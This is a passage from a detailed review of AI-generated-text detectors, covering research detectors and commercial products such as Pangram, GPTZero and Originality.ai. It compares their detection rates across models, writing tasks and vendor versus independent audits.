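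The researchers trained two detectors to mark the AI passages, a large one built on Mistral 7B and a much smaller one built on a multilingual model called mmBERT. They scored them with F1, calculated here from precision $P$, the share of marked passages that really contain AI text, and recall $R$, the share of AI passages found:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. On texts of 2,000 words or more, for example, the larger detector had a precision of about 0.95, meaning nearly everything it marked was AI text, but its recall was 0.15, which gives an F1 of about 0.26. The score counts a passage as found even if the detector put its boundaries in the wrong place.

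| Family that wrote the AI passages | F1, larger detector | F1, smaller detector |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini | 0.82 to 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| GigaChat, a Russian family | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Cohere | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| ruGPT, an older Russian family, and early Llama | at most 0.50 | at most 0.50 |

The two detectors were trained on the same data, but GigaChat's text was hard for only one of them to detect. Across 28 generators, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.40, so a tester can't use one detector's weaknesses to predict another's.

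*LLMTrace* attributes the low scores to model size, but on thin evidence. The larger detector scored 0.48 on text from models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.90 on text from models with 8 to 30 billion. The smaller detector scored 0.45 and 0.75. Each of these size groups had only 32 test texts, compared with 4,539 from leading closed models.

The small models were also rare in the detectors' training data, as *LLMTrace* acknowledges, and this may be the better explanation. In a separate test on whole texts, a detector trained on both languages caught 92.6% of the text from the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, and a Russian-only detector caught 94.7% of the text from ruGPT. These rates are among the lowest in that test but still high. Text from small models evidently isn't hard to recognise in itself, although short passages inside a human text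 are harder to find than whole documents.

Detectors may still recognize text from a model family missing from their training data if that data is varied enough. *LLMTrace* uses text from 38 models in its whole-text training data. The researchers retrained the smaller detector three times, each time leaving out one family and then testing on a model from that family. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate went from 94.1% to 94.7% without DeepSeek, from 85.9% to 84.6% without Mistral and from 93.4% to 93.2% without Llama.

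These losses are far smaller than the one M4GT-Bench found for BLOOMz, presumably because text from the remaining families was similar enough to text from the missing one. That is especially likely for the DeepSeek test, because its model was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained, and removing the DeepSeek family would have left other Qwen models in the training data. The test also kept the same sources of human text and the same kinds of prompt, so it measures only the effect of a new generator.

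### The writing task can matter more than the generator

*DetectZoo* puts 36 public text detectors into one toolkit so researchers can run them the same way. The results can differ from those first published. The detector GECScore had an AUROC of 0.89 on news texts in its original paper, but it scored 0.45 in *DetectZoo* with the configuration described in that paper.

One of the toolkit's tests covers six models and four writing tasks, all based on BBC news articles. The tasks are rewriting an article, polishing it, expanding it and generating a new one. The table gives Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC.

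| Generator | Rewrite | Polish | Expand | Generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The choice of generator changed AUROC by at most 0.11 for newly generated articles, but by 0.42 for rewrites. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.27 on ChatGPT's rewrites, which means it usually rated the human original as more machine-like than the rewrite. A vendor or researcher who tested only newly generated text would conclude that the detector works on all six models.

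*DetectZoo* concludes that GPT-4o and Qwen2 7B are consistently the hardest to detect and Llama 3 the easiest. This holds for Fast-DetectGPT's average over the four tasks, but not for every task. Fast-DetectGPT found ChatGPT's rewrites harder to detect than GPT-4o's, and among polished articles it had the most trouble with DeepSeek's. ReMoDetect, a trained detector, did worst on Llama 3 when the task was to expand an article. The overall pattern is a reason to include GPT-4o and Qwen in a test, but it doesn't show which model will be hardest for a particular detector.

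IMBD, the detector that scores text by its machine-like style, varied much less. Its AUROC on rewrites ranged from 0.80 for GPT-4o to 0.97 for Llama 3, and on newly generated articles it was above 0.99 for all six models. A RoBERTa detector that OpenAI built for GPT-2 varied far more. In another of the toolkit's tests on news, it scored 0.93 on Llama 3 but 0.47 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.41 on GPT-4o, although all three models are from the same period.

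### High scores on ageing models

All of RAID's generators date from 2023 or earlier, and none is a Claude, Gemini or Qwen model. Dugan and colleagues expected the collection to become outdated and planned to update it. They have since added computer code and Czech and German news, but their project page lists the same 11 models. The latest news item on that page is from January 2025. *DetectZoo* describes its datasets as static snapshots that may not represent newer models. The newest generators in *LLMTrace*'s published results are from July 2025.

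Detectors have become much better at RAID. In a competition described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), nine teams entered 23 detectors, and detectors from several teams caught over 99% of the AI texts at a 5% false positive rate. The best of the original 12 detectors had caught 85%. The entrants could train on text from every model and subject in the test, so the result shows that one detector can detect text from all 11 models when it has trained on them, but not how well it would detect text from a new model.

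RAID's public leaderboard still receives entries. Trinka (2026), which sells a detector, announced in July 2026 that its detector ranked first for academic text. A RAID ranking does not directly measure how well a detector identifies text from models released since 2023.

The leaderboard relies on developers to report whether they trained on RAID. Dugan and colleagues keep the labels for 10% of the data secret so that developers can't train on them. They warn that detectors will overfit to the benchmark anyway, because developers will keep whichever changes raise their score.

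Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *WAVEDETECT*, give an example of how little a detector's RAID score can indicate about its accuracy on other models. Their detector analyses how the probability of each token rises and falls through a text. They trained one version on all of RAID's training texts and another on a subset that excluded disguised text and text generated with random sampling. They tested both versions on RAID and on newer models from EvoBench, and compared them with Binoculars, which was not trained on RAID. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over several versions of each EvoBench model.

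| Detector | RAID | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveDetect, all of RAID | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| WaveDetect, subset of RAID | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The version trained on all of RAID beat Binoculars by 14 points on RAID but scored below it on all four EvoBench families. The version trained on less data did worse on RAID and better on all four families. Liu and colleagues think that training on disguised text made it harder for the detector to tell human writing from AI writing. They also describe RAID's models as old or weak and call for large datasets with modern ones.

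Different testers can get different results for the same detector, so Binoculars' lead over the first version is less certain than it appears in the table. On a random sample of 10,000 RAID texts, *DetectZoo* measured an AUROC of 0.74 for Binoculars, compared with 0.84 in the other study. Both studies measured 0.83 for RADAR.

Most of the first version's drop seems to come from different subjects and prompts rather than newer models. Its AUROC on GPT-4 was 0.99 in RAID but 0.80 in EvoBench. RAID used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is also the earliest in EvoBench, and the detector's AUROC varied by less than 0.01 between EvoBench's GPT-4 versions. It did slightly better on GPT-4o and Claude, which RAID lacks, than on GPT-4.

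The larger *LLMTrace* classifier shows a similar drop. It was 98.5% accurate on *LLMTrace*'s own test texts. On MAGE, an older collection with text from 27 models, its AUROC was 0.79, while a detector of the same kind trained on MAGE reached 0.99. A detector's score on a benchmark it was trained on may not hold for text on other subjects, even from the same models.

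## Independent tests of commercial detectors

A company that sells a detector can train it on any text and replace it at any time, while customers see only the verdicts. Outsiders can still test the detector by submitting new texts of known origin and counting its mistakes. Researchers have repeatedly tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai this way. By mid-2026, all three caught nearly everything that the leading assistants wrote from a plain prompt. They missed much more when a model worked from a person's writing, and how much they missed in those cases depended heavily on the model.

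### Text written from a plain prompt

In August 2025, Jabarian and Imas published a test based on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The researchers gave the models the topic and a target length, and asked for clear, human-like writing.

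Pangram missed at most 2% of the texts for any combination of model and genre, Originality.ai at most 4.5% and GPTZero at most 7%. All three did worst on restaurant reviews written by Gemini. The old GPT-2 detector missed up to 51%, even though it flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

These miss rates are flattering, because Jabarian and Imas, like Yang and colleagues, chose the thresholds using the labelled test texts. Each detector had a separate threshold for each genre, and Pangram's ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1, the highest possible score, for novels. The study also gives results for a fixed threshold of 0.5:

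| Share of texts missed at a threshold of 0.5 | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Human texts flagged | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Without the tuning, Originality.ai missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts but under 3% of Gemini's. Its scores separated Opus 4's novel excerpts from human ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9999). But Opus 4's excerpts scored only 0.42 higher than human ones on average, compared with 0.97 for Gemini's, so many of them fell below 0.5. The tuned threshold for novels, 0.003, was low enough to catch nearly all of them.

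The gap between Opus 4 and Gemini was smaller with a single threshold for all genres, set to flag about 1% of human passages, but Originality.ai still missed 13.7% of Opus 4's texts, compared with 0.4% of Gemini's.

GPTZero gave nearly every text in this study a score close to 0 or 1. It flagged the same 0.7% of human passages, about 14, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. When Jabarian and Imas capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, GPTZero could meet the cap only at a threshold that classified every text as human, so its miss rate rose to 100%.

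GPTZero has since objected that the researchers read the wrong field in its API output. That might explain the odd scores. The company ran the benchmark again in 2026 and reports an accuracy of 99.5% for its own detector, 99.1% for Pangram and 85% for Originality.ai. GPTZero has an interest in the result, and the test texts had been available for months by then. Still, the 85% agrees with the original study, since the miss rates in the table imply the same accuracy for Originality.ai if the human passages are pooled with the texts from all four models.

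Newer versions of the detectors did better on plain prompts. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested Pangram 3.3.2, Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 and the GPTZero model of 11 May 2026. It used each product's verdict at the default setting. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 99 passages of about 500 words from short prompts, such as a request for a story about a lost dog.

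Of these 297 passages, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Claude wrote all three missed passages. With 99 passages per model, a detector that misses none of a model's passages could still have a true miss rate of up to 3% for that model.

Pangram and GPTZero also flagged none of the 495 human passages in the test. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of which were fiction. In the 2025 test, it had flagged only 0.1% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5. The two tests used different human texts, but Originality.ai may have improved at detecting Claude's writing partly because it became more likely to flag any text.

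A smaller test had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested detectors to choose one for estimating how many of the web pages that AI search engines cite are machine-written. The test set had 200 human texts from RAID and 200 new texts written by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each new text began with the first four words of a human one. Pangram and GPTZero classified all 400 correctly. Each model wrote only 65 or 70 of the texts, so the test can't rule out a 4% miss rate for any one of them.

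Allaham and Diakopoulos then ran both detectors on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Pangram classified 33 of the articles as human and GPTZero 32, which would be a miss rate of about 31% if AI wrote them all, but nobody has confirmed that it did. Both detectors classified 23 of the same articles as human, and people may have written some of those. Which models the sites use is also unknown, so the result can't show whether either detector has trouble with a particular model.

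### Eight open models

Those three tests all used text from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Anand and colleagues compared detectors on text from eight post-trained open models. The makers of all three commercial detectors donated the credits. Three of the eight models are different sizes of Qwen2.5, and Tulu 3 is a retrained version of Llama 3.1, although Anand and colleagues describe the eight as families. Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 both come from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model received a short description of a text and its opening words, and wrote the rest.

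The table gives accuracy on a mixture of human and AI texts, with each detector's threshold at 0.5.

| Model | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 96.9% | 90.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 97.0% | 91.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 100% | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.8% | 91.6% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 88.7% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.9% | 86.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.4% | 93.5% | 88.3% |
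| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 83.7% | 90.9% |

Each detector had its lowest score on a different model. GPTZero's accuracy was 13 points lower on Qwen2.5 14B than on Mistral. If half of the texts in each test were human and GPTZero made the same mistakes on those texts both times, the share of AI text it missed must have been about 27 percentage points higher for Qwen than for Mistral. Pangram made no mistakes on either model. Originality.ai's scores are harder to interpret because it flagged more human texts than the other two.

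Pangram's low score on Llama probably comes from the particular scientific abstracts in the comparison, not from any difficulty with Llama. The published averages add up only if Llama was the one model that Anand and colleagues scored on scientific abstracts, where Pangram's accuracy was 60%. Pangram made almost no mistakes on the other four kinds of text. In another part of the study, it caught 99.8% of 500 texts by the same Llama model, including 100 scientific abstracts.

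That larger set covers 11 open models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. Pangram's detection rate ranged from 95.6% for OLMo 3 to 100% for Gemma 2. These rates are good evidence that Pangram works on small open assistants as well as on the leading commercial ones, at least when they write freely. In the same study, however, both Pangram and GPTZero missed most of the text from base models.

### Imitating an author's style

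In the second half of its test, Epoch AI showed each model five passages by each of 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each author, it asked for a new piece in the same style on a subject the model chose. The plain prompts described earlier asked for texts on the same topics, so the two sets differ mainly in whether the model had the author's writing to imitate.

The first number in each cell is the share of all imitations that the detector missed, and the second is the share it missed in scientific writing alone.

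| Generator | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% / 12% | 8% / 15% | 12% / 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5% / 15% | 10% / 21% | 27% / 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% / 48% | 14% / 36% | 14% / 27% |

Pangram was least accurate on text from Gemini, and Originality.ai on text from GPT-5.5. With 99 texts per model, chance would not easily produce differences this large. GPTZero's three rates are close enough that chance could explain the differences. Which model is hardest to detect therefore depends on the commercial detector, as it did with research detectors.

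Pangram's weakness with Gemini was mostly in science. It missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages (48%) but only four of its 66 blog posts and stories. With so few passages, the 48% is imprecise, but the true rate is very likely above 30%. The test wasn't designed to explain why scientific prose was harder to detect, which one would need to know before concluding that Pangram handles Gemini badly in general.

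### Rewriting a person's text

Nakajima and Mizuno tested the same version of Pangram, 3.3.2, on the rewritten PNAS abstracts they had used for their own detectors. They submitted each of the 23 model versions' rewrites of the same 400 abstracts, along with 5,000 human abstracts. Pangram labels a text as fully AI-generated, AI-assisted or fully human-written, and they counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram called it fully human-written.

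Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%) but missed about a third of the rewrites. The share it missed varied widely by model, at 6.5% for GPT-5 and 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

GPT-5 was the easiest of the 23 versions for Pangram, although it was one of the two on which the accuracy of Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors fell sharply when they were trained only on earlier versions. GPT-5 had been out for about a year by the time of the test, so Pangram had plenty of time to collect its text. Muse-Glimmer came out in August 2026, but Epoch AI had already tested Pangram 3.3.2 in June. Unless the company changed the detector without changing the version number, it can't have trained it on Muse-Glimmer's output. Pangram's failure on Muse-Glimmer resembles the failures on unseen models in researchers' own experiments, but it occurred in a product that journals and conferences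 were using.

A model's age did not predict how well Pangram detected its text. The rank correlation between release date and miss rate was 0.25, which is not statistically significant. With only 23 model versions, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.4 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate trend. But the result does rule out a simple rule such as "the newer the model, the worse the detection".

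Pangram missed some of the rewrites because its threshold for flagging text is strict. Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors flagged 1% of human-written abstracts, about 50 times Pangram's rate, and Pangram would presumably have caught more rewrites with a looser threshold. The comparison also favours their detectors, which were trained on abstracts from the same journal.

Pangram received the rewrites with their original typography, which could have revealed that they were AI-written, but it still missed most of Muse-Glimmer's.

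Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026. Desai and colleagues tested the newer version 4.1 on texts from 24 public benchmarks, as a comparison for the general-purpose models they were studying. Version 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human-written English texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram, so this isn't an independent audit. The 97% figure also combines results on text from many generators.

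The 97% also excludes rewrites, because Desai and colleagues decided that the benchmarks and Pangram define AI text too differently for a fair score. The benchmarks count a text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, even if the edit changed only about 2% of the words, while Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing. The result therefore doesn't show whether version 4.1 fixed the problem with rewritten abstracts.

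### Why the audits disagree

Pangram 3.3.2 detected all 297 passages generated from plain prompts in one test, but missed 319 of 400 rewrites by Muse-Glimmer in another. Both tests used the same version, so an update can't explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is that the models had different amounts of human writing to work from. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed none of the 99 scientific passages that the models wrote from a plain prompt, but missed 25 of the 99 that the same models wrote on the same topics in imitation of a scientist. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, the models had to keep the content of a human abstract, which left them even less freedom. Open detectors also have difficulty with text based on human writing. Perrone and Romano's results for Fast-DetectGPT were far worse on rewrites than on text that a model wrote from a topic.

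General-purpose models also have this problem when used as detectors. In a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 96.5% of texts that AI had planned and written, but 81.2% of those in which a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or edited the prose. Some of those edits were so light that the text could reasonably be called human.

Genre matters mainly in combination with the task. Pangram reliably detected scientific writing when the models wrote freely, but when they imitated a human example, it missed 25% of scientific passages, 4% of blog posts and 1% of stories. The strict conventions of scientific prose may leave less room for a model's own habits to show when it has a human example to follow.

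Results also varied within science. Pangram missed 45.2% of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences but 26.5% of those in the social sciences. The same 23 model versions rewrote the abstracts in every field, so the choice of generator can't explain the difference. A journal could get a better or worse result than the published average because of its subject.

Length alone can't explain the gap, although short texts are also harder to detect. For each model, Jabarian and Imas separately tested about 160 texts under 50 words long. Their figures imply that GPTZero missed about 2% of GPT-4.1's short texts and 16% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, while Pangram missed under 1% and about 4%. A few of these texts may have been unusually easy to detect, since one example in the study is Claude declining to write the passage. The rewritten abstracts were several times longer (the prompt set a limit of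 250 words), but Pangram still did much worse on them.

The audits also differ in what they count as a miss. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict on an entirely AI-written text as a miss. Counting these verdicts as detections would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Originality.ai doesn't return mixed verdicts.

The choice of how to count mixed verdicts made a bigger difference for the 105 web articles. Pangram called only 58 of them fully AI-generated, a miss rate of 45% if no other verdict counts as a detection. Allaham and Diakopoulos counted 14 of the 17 mixed verdicts as AI based on their confidence scores, which lowered the miss rate to 31%. Nakajima and Mizuno used the most lenient rule, counting every "AI-assisted" label as a detection. Epoch AI's rule could only have made Pangram's results on the abstracts worse.

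Companies update their detectors, which makes older test results hard to use. GPTZero complains that blog posts and academic papers ignore these updates, and gives the example of a well-known study that mentions the GPTZero version only in its code repository. The complaint is self-interested but fair. Jabarian and Imas list the version of each product's API, which isn't necessarily the version of the model behind it. They found that Originality.ai missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's text at the default threshold. This shows how much a detector can miss at its default setting, but it's a poor guide to how Originality.ai performs today.

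### Models and products the audits leave out

The last reason the audits disagree is that they used text from different models. Three of them used only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and detector makers have the strongest reason to collect text from those models. These three audits found very few misses on plain prompts, but they would probably have found few even if the detectors were much weaker on other developers' models. The table shows which developers' models the audits covered, excluding the pooled benchmarks on which Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1.

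| Developer | Free writing | Imitating an author | Rewriting a human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All three products | All three products | Pangram only |
| Anthropic | All three products | All three products | Not tested |
| Google | All three products | All three products | Not tested |
| Meta | All three products, on one small Llama model | Not tested | Pangram only |
| Alibaba | All three products, on small Qwen2.5 models | Not tested | Pangram only |
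| Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI | All three products, on one or two small models each | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, xAI and MiniMax | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The audits have the largest gaps on human text rewritten by a model, which seems to be the hardest kind to detect. They tested only Pangram on rewrites, and only on those by three companies' models. None of the rewrites were by Claude, so the audits give no miss rate for any commercial detector on human text that Claude has rewritten. People often ask assistants to rewrite drafts, and the three products' miss rates of 0% to 2% on text Claude wrote from plain prompts don't show how often they would miss its rewrites.

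The audits also lack open models from Chinese companies other than Alibaba, and the Alibaba versions tested on all three products date from 2024. An audit would need only a few hundred texts each from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which seem to share some of Claude's traits, to check whether detectors that catch Claude also catch them.

The audits also don't include Turnitin, whose detector is part of plagiarism-checking software that many universities use, or Copyleaks, another commercial detector. The three detectors they did test had different weaknesses, so the results can't be assumed to apply to either product. A university that relies on Turnitin would need a separate test of that product, using the kinds of essays its students write and the models they are likely to use.

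## What detector makers claim about new models, and what outsiders found

Outside researchers may need months to test detectors on a new language model's text, while the companies that make the detectors often publish a test within a day of the model's release. For the first few weeks, their results may be the only ones available, and only they know what text they trained their detectors on. But they also have a product to sell. They choose the prompts, generate the texts and can decide whether to publish after seeing the results, so their published launch-day results may leave out some bad ones.

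A launch-day test has one advantage over most benchmarks because the model is almost certainly new to the detector. A high detection rate therefore shows that the detector works on at least some text from an unseen model. Whether that result extends to other text from the model depends on what else in the test was new, such as the prompts and the subject.

### Two companies test GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Emi (2025), a co-founder of Pangram, published Pangram's results the same day in *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?*. Emi first tested a speech arguing that shrimp is better than lobster. Pangram flagged it as AI-written, while GPTZero, Originality.ai and three other detectors classified it as human-written.

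Emi then gave GPT-5 ten prompts meant to stretch its creativity, including a story about a snowy owl in New York and a crochet pattern for a balloon animal. Pangram flagged all ten responses, while GPTZero flagged none and gave an AI probability of at most 29%. Pangram posted the prompts, responses and results online, so anyone could repeat this part of the test.

The larger test covered GPT-5, three variants of it and two open-weight models that OpenAI had released a few days earlier. Pangram missed 18 of 18,673 texts, including seven of GPT-5's 3,675. Emi wrote that the company had not yet seen Pangram fail on any language model.

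GPTZero published its own figures later that month. *GPTZero detects GPT-5 even better in our August update* (Napier, 2025) compares a version that had not trained on GPT-5's text with one that had, both at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Caught before training on GPT-5 text | Caught after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 96.1% | 98.1% |

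Training on the new text cut misses by about half for GPT-5 and nano, and by more for mini. This comparison is more informative than most vendor claims because it shows how often the detector missed text from a model it hadn't trained on, and how much training helped. Napier doesn't give the number of texts, though, so it's hard to tell how much of a two- or three-point difference is noise.

Emi's result for GPTZero is very hard to reconcile with Napier's. If GPTZero caught 95% of texts like those ten, it would miss all ten about once in ten trillion tries. The two companies must have tested different kinds of text, different versions of GPTZero or different thresholds. Emi wanted unusual creative writing, while Napier describes prompts for various subjects and document types. Napier's "previous" version may also have come out after Emi's test.

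Napier's detection rates are for a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, but GPTZero's website may flag fewer. In GPTZero's technical report, Adam and colleagues describe a final step that changes low-confidence AI verdicts to human ones to avoid false accusations. A teacher using the website can therefore get a lower detection rate than Napier's.

Both companies' figures for their own detectors are far above the 26.6% that Nakajima and Mizuno measured on GPT-5 for detectors trained only on earlier OpenAI models. The commercial detectors had much more varied training data and an easier task, since Nakajima and Mizuno's texts were rewrites of human abstracts, which are harder to detect. The launch-day tests don't show which difference mattered more.

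Pangram's *Can AI Detectors Catch GPT-4.5?*, written for an earlier release, explains why the company expects its detector to work on new models. It cites the detector's size, the millions of examples in its training data, their variety, and a training loop that looks for the detector's mistakes. *LLMTrace* provides some outside support for the value of varied data, because a detector trained on text from dozens of models performed only slightly worse when the researchers left out one model family. The training loop is a weaker reason, because the version that Emi and Spero described in 2024 looks only for human text wrongly flagged as AI.

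### Pangram and GPT-5.4

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, and this time outsiders tested the same detector at about the same time as its maker.

*Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (Masrour, 2026) reported Pangram's results the next day. Masrour first reused the ten prompts from the GPT-5 test, and Pangram flagged all ten responses. The company then generated 1,141 texts with prompts for a range of uses. Pangram labelled 1,135 of them (99.5%) as fully AI-generated, although it had not been trained on GPT-5.4's output.

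Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and several older models rewrite 100 scientific abstracts from 2010, then submitted the originals and the rewrites to Pangram 3.2. The detector identified nearly all of the older models' rewrites and made no mistakes on the human originals. But it labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's rewrites as AI or AI-assisted, and the rest as human.

| | Pangram's test | Ren and colleagues' test |
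|---|---|---|
| Texts by GPT-5.4 | 1,141, for various uses | 100 rewritten scientific abstracts |
| Source of the prompts | Pangram's own data pipeline | A published study of AI use in science |
| Labels counted as a detection | Fully AI-generated | AI or AI-assisted |
| Detection rate | 99.5% | 34% |

Sampling error can't explain the gap, because a result of 34% on 100 abstracts is compatible with a true rate between about 25% and 44%. The counting rules don't explain it either, because Ren and colleagues used the more lenient rule. Pangram supplied the credits for their tests, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

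Ren and colleagues say the reason is unclear. They suggest that the texts may have differed in length, or that the study's prompt and abstracts may have been unlike Pangram's training data. But the older models rewrote the same abstracts with the same prompt, and Pangram caught nearly all of those rewrites, so something about GPT-5.4's writing must also have contributed.

Pangram made its test texts with the same kind of pipeline that produces its training data, so the prompts probably resembled those the detector was trained on and only the model was new. In Ren and colleagues' test, the model was new and the task probably was too. One possible explanation for both results is that the older models left recognisable patterns in everything they wrote, including rewrites, while GPT-5.4 left them mainly in text it wrote freely.

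If so, both figures can be correct. Pangram could detect GPT-5.4 in the kinds of text the company tests, even though it missed most of the abstracts the model rewrote. Someone who read only Masrour's post would have had no warning of the second result. The question in the post's title is whether Pangram works on GPT-5.4, and a single percentage can't answer that for every use of the model.

### What changed in May

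When Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 of its detector on 13 May 2026, it acknowledged that customers might have noticed the detector passing some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The company said it had concentrated on reducing these misses, and reported a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and a more than fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7.

The announcement doesn't give the miss rates behind those multiples. If a threefold improvement means a third as many misses, the miss rate might have fallen from 3% to 1%, which would hardly matter to most users, or from 60% to 20%, which would still leave a serious weakness. The announcement also gives no separate figure for GPT-5.4, although the company says the new version detects that model better.

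Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on GPT-5.4's abstracts had risen sharply in version 3.3.2, released on 18 May. They presume that Pangram had added text from GPT-5.4 to its training data. This is likely, because Masrour had written in March that the company would do so.

Pangram's own documents don't confirm it, however. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), a model card summarizing the detector's design and test results, lists no change to "Model Training" since version 3.2. This may mean the training method stayed the same while the data changed. The model card also describes a new scale for the detector's score, on which 0.25 or less means human. A change in how the detector converts scores into labels could affect its detection rate without any new training text.

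Two smaller updates followed version 3.3, and they probably explain little of the improvement. Version 3.3.1 changed how the detector divides documents longer than 450 words, and most abstracts are shorter than that. Version 3.3.2 fixed a bug and changed fewer than 3% of predictions, although those changes could have been concentrated in one kind of text.

The improvement came almost ten weeks after GPT-5.4's release. Pangram has updated its detector much faster before. When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, Pangram prepared new training data the next day, trained over the following two days and released an updated detector on 17 May. In March 2026, its detector had missed only six of 1,141 texts in the company's own launch-day test, which resembled the training data. That result may have reassured Pangram as well as its customers, and made retraining seem less urgent.

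The update also didn't solve the problem for later models, since version 3.3.2 missed most of the abstracts that Muse-Glimmer rewrote. Ren and colleagues' test-time adaptation is meant to shorten the recurring delay before detectors can recognize a new model's text.

### What GPTZero's technical report discloses

A technical report could show which models a detector was trained on and how well it detects text from each one, as well as from models its makers deliberately left out of training. GPTZero's report gives only part of this information.

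Adam and colleagues mostly identify the models that wrote the training text by company, not by version. They tested the detector on text from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, with 250 texts per model in each of five categories. They don't say whether the detector had trained on text from any of these four models, so it's unclear whether the results measure its accuracy on familiar models or unseen ones.

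They give detection rates for each kind of text, with all four models combined. The rates below use each product's own verdict, so the false positive rates differ between products.

| Kind of text | GPTZero 4.1b | Pangram 3.1 | Originality.ai Lite 1.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 99.2% | 87.2% | 95.1% |
| Creative writing | 97.4% | 96.0% | 92.1% |
| Essays | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
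| Paper reviews | 99.7% | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Product reviews | 98.3% | 88.8% | 82.6% |

Pangram missed 128 of the 1,000 abstracts. If all 128 came from one model, it missed 51% of that model's abstracts. GPTZero did worst on creative writing, where it could have missed up to 10.4% of a single model's texts. Adam and colleagues must have known which model wrote each text, so they could have reported these rates without running another test.

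GPTZero comes first or nearly first in every row of its own comparison, and Pangram comes first in Emi's. Both sets of figures could still be accurate. GPTZero found Pangram relatively weak on scientific abstracts, which agrees with what Ren and colleagues found soon afterwards and with Nakajima and Mizuno's later results. But each company chose a test on which its own product did well and its rival did worse, so customers comparing the products need a test that neither company designed.

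GPTZero says on its website that its detector often catches new models easily without an update. In the company's technical report, Adam and colleagues are more cautious. They warn that even careful data collection can leave blind spots, and mention poor results on weaker models such as GPT-2 and Meta's OPT. They call generalisation especially important because the text users submit changes as developers release new models. They also want a public benchmark that regularly adds new model versions.

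Their internal test set would not fully solve the problem. Its 40,000 documents come from the same collection as the training data, with some unfamiliar datasets added, and by their own account, scores on familiar data are too optimistic.

GPTZero also lets users dispute a verdict, and it groups the disputed documents to find kinds of text that its training data covers poorly. This should work well for false accusations, because writers know when they wrote something themselves. It probably works less well for missed AI text, since a teacher usually can't tell that a "human" verdict on an essay is wrong. If the detector misses text from a new model, it might therefore receive few complaints.

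### Pangram's figures for each model

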